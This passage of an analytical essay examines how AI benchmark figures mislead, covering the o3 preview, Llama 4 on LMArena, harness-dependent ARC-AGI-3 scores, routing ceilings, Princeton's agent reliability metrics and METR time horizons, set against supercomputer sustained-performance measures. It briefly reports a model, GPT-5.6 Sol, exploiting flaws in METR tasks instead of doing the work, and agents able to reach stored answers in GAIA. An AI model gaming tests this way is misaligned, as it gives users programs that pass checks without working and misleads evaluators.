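A headline result could differ greatly from the performance of the product. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, performed on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at a cost of $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training set.

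Four months later, OpenAI released a product called o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model from the preview and did not offer the preview's level of test-time compute. At high effort, it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept the 82% off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles came back first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%.

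The pattern was similar in mathematics. The preview of o3 raised the best result on FrontierMath from 2% to 25%, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI's o3*, which summarizes a newsletter post by the researcher Nathan Lambert. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Meta's case came in the same month and involved no extra computing. Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a rating that put it second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

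Both headlines misled buyers, but they differed as forecasts. The o3 preview showed what reasoning models could do with enough computing power, and later products surpassed it. OpenAI's launch page lists Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Someone who discounted the preview's 87.5% because nobody could afford that much computing would have been right about 2025 but badly wrong about 2026. Meta's rating mostly showed that tuning a model to voters' preferences gets it more votes.

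### What launch pages now disclose

Launch announcements have improved since then, though unevenly. On its page for Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI gives the number of attempts where it matters, as with the scores of 88.0% and 99.2% for reverse engineering. It also warns that it ran its tests in a research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. It lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but the comparison tables have no column for cost per task. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI gives the time per task instead. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

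Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1, the same month, gave better information about noise. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, reports that Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of running scientific investigations by computer. The standard error helps in comparing two companies' results for the same model. Fable 5 scored 24.7% in Anthropic's setup and 21.4% in OpenAI's table. The difference is smaller than the standard error, so it isn't evidence that either company favoured its own product. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, more than double either figure, which is clearly a real gain.

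People who repeat a score often omit the conditions disclosed in its footnote. OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote explaining that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness. Many outlets repeated the comparison without this caveat, and TNW admits that it was one of them. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. That is still an enormous advance, and OpenAI would have lost very little by reporting the fairer comparison.

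OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reasonably defends the company's setup by noting that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model. That argument justifies quoting 99.9% for Astra, but not putting that figure next to an untuned score for Sol.

### Scores plotted against cost

A chart of score against cost shows much of this. After testing the o3 preview, ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include a measure of efficiency, starting with cost. In his original post, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Lambert told readers to look closely at the price axis of the chart. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the foundation's yearly contest, gave both score and cost for the winning result on the harder ARC-AGI-2, 24% at $0.20 a task.

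A reader of such a chart can ignore every point that another point beats on both score and cost. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier. Of the twelve results that ARC Prize published for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, only two are on the frontier, 98.6% for $17,332 and 99.9% for $18,817. Both used OpenAI's own features. All six runs in the Standard harness cost more and scored less, so a customer who can use OpenAI's features has no reason to choose the Standard harness.

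When extra spending barely raises a score, the last point can be very expensive. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that on CursorBench, a programming test, Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 a task and Fable 5 at max effort scored 70.5% at $17.32. A table of scores alone would rank Fable 5 first, but most buyers would probably choose Opus 5, and the half-point difference could easily be luck. Artificial Analysis breaks down Fable 5.1's results on its index by reasoning effort and reports a similar trade-off within that one model.

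Dollars are an awkward unit for this because prices change. One of the preview's runs covered 400 public puzzles at six samples each. In December 2024, the programmer Willison recorded its cost as $6,677 in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for the same run. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so the foundation used other models' prices and revised its figures twice. According to the page, the foundation now uses $80 per million tokens, which would make the run's 111 million tokens cost about $8,900. The listed figure works out at about $600 per million, so that row presumably still uses the price from the first revision. The token count has not changed, so a published curve should include it.

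### The opposite complaint

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks understate what AI can do because they usually report one model answering each question once. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company known for software that routes each request to a suitable model. They tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, collecting ten answers from each model to each question.

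Fowler and colleagues' main idea is ideal routing, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, and another model does the reverse. Each scores 50%, but an ideal router scores 100%. Across the 16 benchmarks, they estimate that ideal routing would raise average accuracy from 82.4% for the best single model to 88.8% and cut the error rate by 54%.

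This estimate corrects for the same luck that inflates the best of several runs. With only ten answers from each model, the model that looks best on a question may just have been lucky. The correction lowers the average for ideal routing only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on BigCodeBench, a programming test, it lowers the result from 53.6% to 49.1%. It extrapolates from ten answers per question, and the researchers' simulations suggest that the simplest form of extrapolation needs about fifty, so they had to use a more flexible curve.

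The 54% also depends on the averaging method. It is the mean of 16 separate percentage reductions in errors, which are largest on benchmarks that are nearly solved. On one set of C++ exercises, a rise from 95.1% to 99.3% counts as an 86% reduction. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do long tasks on a computer, a larger rise from 40.8% to 49.0% counts as only 14%. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%.

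The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", counts a question as solved if any of the 21 models got it right in any of ten tries, a total of 210 answers per question. The abstract describes its comparisons as "at matched cost", but the detailed results give an average cost of $9.34 a question, 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model. The matched-cost description fits the 54% figure, because ideal routing costs less on average than always using the top model.

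As the researchers acknowledge, the 82% also assumes a judge that always picks the right answer and costs nothing. For programming questions, good tests come close to such a judge. For medical calculations, which are also among the 16 benchmarks, a judge that never erred could probably do the calculation itself. The assumption is a bigger problem for multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time. The 100% that Fowler and colleagues report on it for 210 answers is therefore almost no evidence of ability.

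Ideal routing assumes less, but the router must still know each model's chance of success on a question before any model answers. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes this from keeping any right answer after the fact. If ten models each have a 10% chance on a question and their errors are independent, the best possible router succeeds 10% of the time, because all the choices are equally poor. Asking all ten and keeping any right answer succeeds 65% of the time. A benchmark that reports the 65% as a "routing" ceiling therefore overstates what any router can achieve.

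With stronger models, both gains may be small. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), Chen had three open models each answer 500 competition mathematics problems 30 times. The best model scored 96.1%. Ideal routing added 1.27 points, and counting a problem as solved if any of the three models got it right added another 0.59. Asking the best model three times did practically as well as asking all three models once, so using different models added almost nothing. Even so, the 1.27 points would be a 33% cut in errors on Fowler and colleagues' preferred measure.

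Routing has less room to help on a test of one subject, though. Fowler and colleagues found in simulations that its advantage grows as the questions become more varied, and real workloads mix subjects. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a cruder kind of routing, which chooses the best open model for each whole benchmark, raised a combined score only from 0.776 to 0.796.

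The savings look easier to obtain than the extra accuracy. Fowler and colleagues estimate that an ideal router could match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. LiteLLM, which sells a router, reports that its own saved 51% across 272,876 requests between April and August 2026, compared with sending everything to the most expensive model. In a blind comparison of 143 answers, an AI judge rated the router's choice at least as good as the existing model's 88% of the time. These are a vendor's figures, and the judge was far from perfect, but the requests came from real customers. For a company with such a router, a benchmark score for one model at full price does not describe ordinary use.

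## Measuring how dependably a model performs

Premise 3 is that it is possible to measure a defensible workload figure for AI. A supercomputer's sustained performance is always a rate of arithmetic, but a model's could mean at least four things: its average success on a single attempt, whether it succeeds every time it repeats the same task, whether it copes when users reword a request or a tool changes, and whether it can finish a long task without a fatal mistake. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a laboratory has to choose what to measure before it can publish a figure.

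### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of solving a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over k attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

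Suppose two agents each average 70% on the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same seven and always fails the other three, so it scores 70% on one attempt, 70% on pass@5 and 70% on pass^5. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task on every attempt, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, and its pass^5 is 0.7^5, or 16.8%.

A programmer with good automatic tests should prefer agent B, because it will solve nearly every task within a few retries. A company with no way to check the answers is better off with agent A. The company can find out which three tasks agent A fails and give those to a person, whereas agent B could fail on any task.

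Real agents fall somewhere between the two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Putting a benchmark average into the formulas is therefore a mistake. DeepSWE-preview, a programming agent in the study of repeated runs described earlier, fixed 34.4% of software faults in one try. If every fault had been equally hard for it, it would have fixed 87.9% within five tries. It actually fixed 52.9%, because extra tries don't help with faults it can never fix. The same mistake makes pass^k look too low, because the agent succeeds every time on some tasks. To publish either figure, a laboratory has to run each task repeatedly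 and count the successes.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. To use that definition, an engineer must know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and how often, and which conditions the guarantee covers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that none of this is settled for AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may encounter web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance.

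The researchers, all at Princeton, instead measure the four properties that Princeton's comment to NIST also covered: consistency between repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. All four recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries. An agent is predictable if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that causes.

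The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not Astra or Fable 5. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state.

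Each agent tried every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded each task five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users, made tools fail at random, and changed date formats and the names of tool settings. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model searched the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

The table lists the twelve metrics and the range of scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, in late November 2026. All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1.

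| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in the types of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and tool calls | 0.68–0.81 |
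| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
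| | Brier score | 1 − average squared gap between confidence and outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity where the agent broke a rule | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Safety is left out of the average so that good scores on the other three can't hide a rare disaster.

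Outcome consistency separates the two agents in the earlier example, with agent A scoring 1 and agent B scoring 0.16. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it. The least accurate agent on the dashboard gets 16.7% of tasks right but ranks fifth of the fifteen on outcome consistency, at 0.80.

In the first version of the paper, this formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, whether the agent had failed one run in five or three. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, a post about that version, that outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. The scores have risen since then, partly because of the correction, though the researchers also changed the set of models.

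The corrected formula still scores erratic agents too high because five runs are a small sample. Agent B's runs will often split more unevenly than 70–30 by chance, so its expected score is 0.33 instead of 0.16. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.20 instead of zero.

### Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Models from all three companies showed a similar pattern.

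Consistency improved little. The most accurate agent on the dashboard gets 80.0% of tasks right and scores 0.85 on outcome consistency. With five runs per task, that score means the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 16% and 23% of its tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order.

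Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve reliably. An agent that gives 80% confidence for every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help someone decide which answers to check.

In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, yet some lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers merely reworded the request. The test of failing tools may have been too mild to show much. The paper's pseudocode makes 20% of tool calls fail but then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. With those settings, the agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls.

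The contrast between accuracy and reliability also depends partly on the scale used to measure improvement. From the dashboard's last-placed agent to its first-placed agent, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability had less room to rise, since the last-placed agent already scored 0.92 on robustness. The first-placed agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller than the last-placed agent's on accuracy and 58% smaller on reliability, so reliability still lags on this measure, but by much less than in the raw scores.

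Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of that difference in reliability, but it is less separate from accuracy than it is meant to be. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The agent with 80.0% accuracy may be doing little more than claiming certainty every time, since it has a Brier score of 0.81 and a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. If anything, this strengthens the finding about consistency, because some of the improvement in the overall score is really improvement in accuracy.

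### Limits of the Princeton results

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and the τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks. The original set had 50, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. These errors distort calibration in particular, because an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if it is marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, while consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. That makes sense for consistency, since an agent that repeats a correct answer is marked wrong every time if the key is wrong.

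In GAIA, the researchers found that agents could reach the answers in a file stored beside the question or look them up on websites that host the benchmark. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name. The agents failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked a software component. The final version fixes these problems, but a less careful group could easily have published the earlier figures as a measure of ordinary performance.

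The weights are also debatable, as the researchers acknowledge. An accountant might want an agent to follow the same steps every time, while someone using it to brainstorm would want variety. Two agents with 27.6% and 44.2% accuracy rank above one with 71.1% on consistency alone, so that ranking is of little use to a buyer who cares mainly about correct answers.

Rabanser and colleagues also used a single scaffold for each benchmark and set the models' temperature to zero where they could. Agents that need a higher temperature to perform best may be less consistent in use than they were in the test. The individual measurements are still useful, because readers can easily understand the share of tasks with mixed results, or the accuracy lost to rewording, without accepting the overall index.

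### Time horizons

None of these metrics deals directly with long tasks, which give an agent more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. METR measures performance on long tasks with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

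METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, or estimates the length when there are no usable times. The professionals know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone familiar with the code might be faster. Agents then attempt each of the suite's 228 tasks several times.

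In March, METR (2026) explained how it turns the results into a horizon. For each agent, it fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

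80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is small, the curve is shallow and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which correspond to a β of about 0.6.

### A constant failure rate

An agent with a 95% chance of getting through each step has only a 36% chance of getting through twenty, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that long tasks might work in much the same way, with an agent running a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by h:

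chance of success = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

The horizon for any success rate p is h × ln(1/p) ÷ ln 2, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 × h, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

Metavert read the figures below from METR's data file in October 2026. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns compare METR's ratio with 0.32 and give the 80% horizon that a constant failure rate would predict.

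| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 0.17 | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 0.19 | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 0.10 | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 0.23 | 124 min |
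| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 0.16 | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 186 min (96–402 min) | 0.18 | 336 min |

All six ratios are below 0.32, so on METR's fit these models are less dependable on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate implies. The evidence is weaker than six matching results suggest, because the models all attempted the same tasks. For four of them, the 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate also lies within METR's interval.

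A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the low ratios even if each task had a constant failure rate. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves every 2 hours on half the tasks and every 48 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is 6.8 hours and its 80% horizon is 1.4 hours, a ratio of 0.20. Some tasks do seem to be much harder for agents than others of the same length, as the GPT-5 results showed.

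The choice of curve also explains some of the difference. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve becomes shallower to fit those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, and the ratio between them rose from 0.10 to more than 0.22. A few failures on very short tasks shouldn't decide whether an agent can be trusted with an hour's work, though the failures were real and a customer would have noticed them.

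METR also tried a Weibull curve, a more general form of Ord's model in which the failure rate can rise or fall as the task goes on. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the usual logistic curve. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. A shared slope means every model has the same ratio, so the spread from 0.10 to 0.23 may be mostly noise.

The choice of curve matters far more at higher success rates. Extending METR's logistic curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under a constant failure rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

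### How precise the horizons are

The confidence intervals are wide mainly because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Using only METR's private tasks lowers that estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

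Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its testers fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. When METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January, it had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The trend is therefore more reliable for a forecaster than any one model's horizon is for a buyer.

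How much a model must improve to double its time horizon depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where difficulty barely rises, a small change in success rate also moves the horizon a long way, which makes it harder to estimate a horizon at 90% or 95% success.

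Cheating can make it impossible to state a reliable horizon. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in some tasks instead of doing the work. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. According to Metavert, METR considered none of the three estimates robust. For a figure about ordinary work, counting the cheating runs as failures seems most sensible, since a customer who asks for a working program has no use for one that passes the test without working.

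METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours under a constant failure rate, or between 4 and 9 hours using the ratios in the table.

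The update also includes work that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. The ratings have risen from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Until now, the horizons have covered only tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a workload figure based on them would cover only those tasks too.

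### How many nines can a test show?

Premise 3 holds for some of these measures. A laboratory can report average success on one attempt, success on all five attempts, and how much accuracy drops when tasks are reworded. Outsiders can repeat these tests if the laboratory states which tasks it used. An 80% time horizon is informative but uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction, and very high reliability is much harder to measure.

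Dependability is also what some users need most. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that when agents work alone and mistakes are serious, the pattern of their failures matters until they are right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but doubt that current kinds of agent are on track to get that close. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, because extending the trend in their first results in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They expect each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be as hard to gain as the one before, but have no data yet to show it.

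To show with 95% confidence that such an agent fails no more than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Showing a success rate of 99.999% with the same confidence takes about 300,000. The accounting study described earlier ran each model 1,280 times, so even if every run had succeeded, it could have shown a success rate of only about 99.8%. The answer key would also need to contain fewer errors than the agent makes, and τ-bench had faults in almost half of its airline tasks.

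## Choosing tasks and weights, and whether a fixed discount could work

The hardest objection to Premise 3 is that AI ability has no common unit. Operations per second can describe both a climate model and a chemistry program, but no similar unit covers fixing a software fault, summarising a contract and rebooking an airline passenger. A single workload figure therefore depends on which tasks its publisher includes and how it weights them.

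### Composite scores for supercomputers

Supercomputing centres faced a milder form of this problem because one machine has to serve many kinds of research. The US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) compares machines by the speed they achieve on scientific problems instead of their theoretical peak. Its measure, Sustained System Performance (SSP), combines the speeds of several programs into one number.

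*The NERSC Sustained System Performance (SSP) Metric* (Kramer, Shalf and Strohmaier, 2005) describes a version of the metric for which NERSC chose seven complete programs from fields such as climate, fusion and chemistry. The staff considered how much computing time each program used, how important it was to its field and whether it would run on different manufacturers' machines. They also tried to anticipate future work, since a new machine might be in use for four to six years. It was hard even to find out what people were already running, since the most common program name in the records was "a.out", which a compiler gives its output when the programmer doesn't choose a name.

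NERSC combined the seven speeds with a geometric mean, which is the seventh root of their product. It had first tried an arithmetic mean and a weighted harmonic mean, but found that the geometric mean balanced the programs better and gave better predictions.

Blue Waters, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, had to sustain at least one petaFLOPS on real scientific work. Its theoretical peak was over 10 petaFLOPS. Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues, in *Analyses and Modeling of Applications Used to Demonstrate Sustained Petascale Performance*, define the acceptance measure, Sustained Petascale Performance (SPP), for one type of node as

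SPP = geometric mean of (each program's speed per node × number of nodes)

Some Blue Waters nodes had only CPUs and others also had a GPU, so the centre calculated SPP for each type and added the results. Each test had to use at least a fifth of the nodes of its type. The operation count was the minimum needed to solve the problem on one core, so work that a program repeated when it ran on thousands of cores did not count.

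*Updating the SPP Benchmark Suite for Extreme-Scale Systems*, by Bauer, Anisimov and colleagues, gives the 2012 results for the CPU nodes. VPIC, which simulates charged particles, did 1.83 × 10¹⁸ operations on 4,608 nodes in 5,811 seconds, or about 68 gigaFLOPS (billion operations a second) per node. Multiplying by roughly 24,200 nodes gives 1.65 petaFLOPS, assuming the program would run as fast per node on the whole machine.

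| Program | Field | Speed scaled to all CPU nodes (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| SPECFEM3D | Earthquakes | 1.66 |
| VPIC | Charged particles | 1.65 |
| PPM | Astrophysics | 1.61 |
| QMCPACK | Materials | 1.28 |
| NWCHEM | Chemistry | 1.16 |
| NAMD | Molecular biology | 0.74 |
| WRF | Weather | 0.62 |
| MILC | Particle physics | 0.54 |

The geometric mean of the eight CPU speeds is 1.063 petaFLOPS, and the GPU nodes brought the total to 1.3. Blue Waters passed, but the CPU result depended on the type of average, since the arithmetic mean of the same speeds is 1.16 and the harmonic mean is 0.97.

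The arithmetic mean gives the machine's overall speed if every program runs for the same time, and the harmonic mean gives it if every program does the same number of operations. The geometric mean has no such direct meaning, but doubling the speed of any one program raises it by the same 9%. Doubling SPECFEM3D's speed would raise the arithmetic mean by 18%, compared with 6% for MILC, so a manufacturer judged by the arithmetic mean would gain most by tuning programs that were already fast.

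The choice of programs also mattered. Without SPECFEM3D, the geometric mean of the other seven is just under one petaFLOPS. Bauer and colleagues considered the original selection fully successful because it included a program from each of the five busiest fields, which accounted for 85% of early use. But including a field doesn't ensure that it gets the right weight. NAMD, which turned out to be the most heavily used program on the machine, ran at 0.74 petaFLOPS. Weighting the 2012 speeds by the five busiest fields' shares of use in 2015–16 gives a geometric mean of roughly 0.85 petaFLOPS.

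After four years, NCSA dropped three programs, including SPECFEM3D, and added four to match what researchers were running. A revision like this keeps the score relevant but makes it harder to compare with earlier scores.

Even so, these alternatives range only from 0.85 to 1.16 petaFLOPS. Any of them would have been a great improvement for a scientist who had seen only a peak above 10 petaFLOPS.

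### How weights can reverse a ranking

With AI models, the choice of weights can change the winner. Suppose two models have these success rates on three types of task:

| Task type | Model A | Model B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Intermediate | 60% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Difficult | 20% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The workload figure is the sum of each success rate multiplied by its weight. With the first set of weights, A scores 63 + 12 + 2 = 77% and B scores 49 + 14 + 5 = 68%. With the second set, A scores 18 + 18 + 10 = 46% and B scores 14 + 21 + 25 = 60%. Every measurement is correct, and the ranking reverses only because the weights changed.

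The two sets of weights could describe the same office. Suppose it has 70 routine tasks, 20 intermediate ones and 10 difficult ones, which take a person 4, 21 and 70 minutes each. Weighting by number of tasks gives the first set, and weighting by working time gives the second, because the three types take up 280, 420 and 700 minutes in total. A manager who wants as many requests as possible completed should choose A, and one who wants to save as much staff time as possible should choose B. If a laboratory says only that its weights reflect "real use", readers can't tell whether it weighted by tasks or by working time.

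An arithmetic mean suits success rates better than the geometric mean that NERSC used for speeds. If the weights are shares of tasks, the arithmetic mean is the share of tasks the model is expected to complete. A geometric mean would be zero for a model that failed every difficult task, even if those tasks were 1% of the work.

If B were better on all three types, it would win with any weights. But in this example, A wins only if twice the routine weight is greater than the intermediate weight plus three times the difficult weight. Publishing that condition would help a buyer more than publishing either total.

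### What NIST's statistical models estimate

Even within one type of task, a benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions that the test could have included.

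If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Treating the questions as a random sample gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Adding new questions would reduce that margin, but repeating the same 200 would not.

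Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, a standard statistical method in other fields that AI testers seldom use. A simple version is

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

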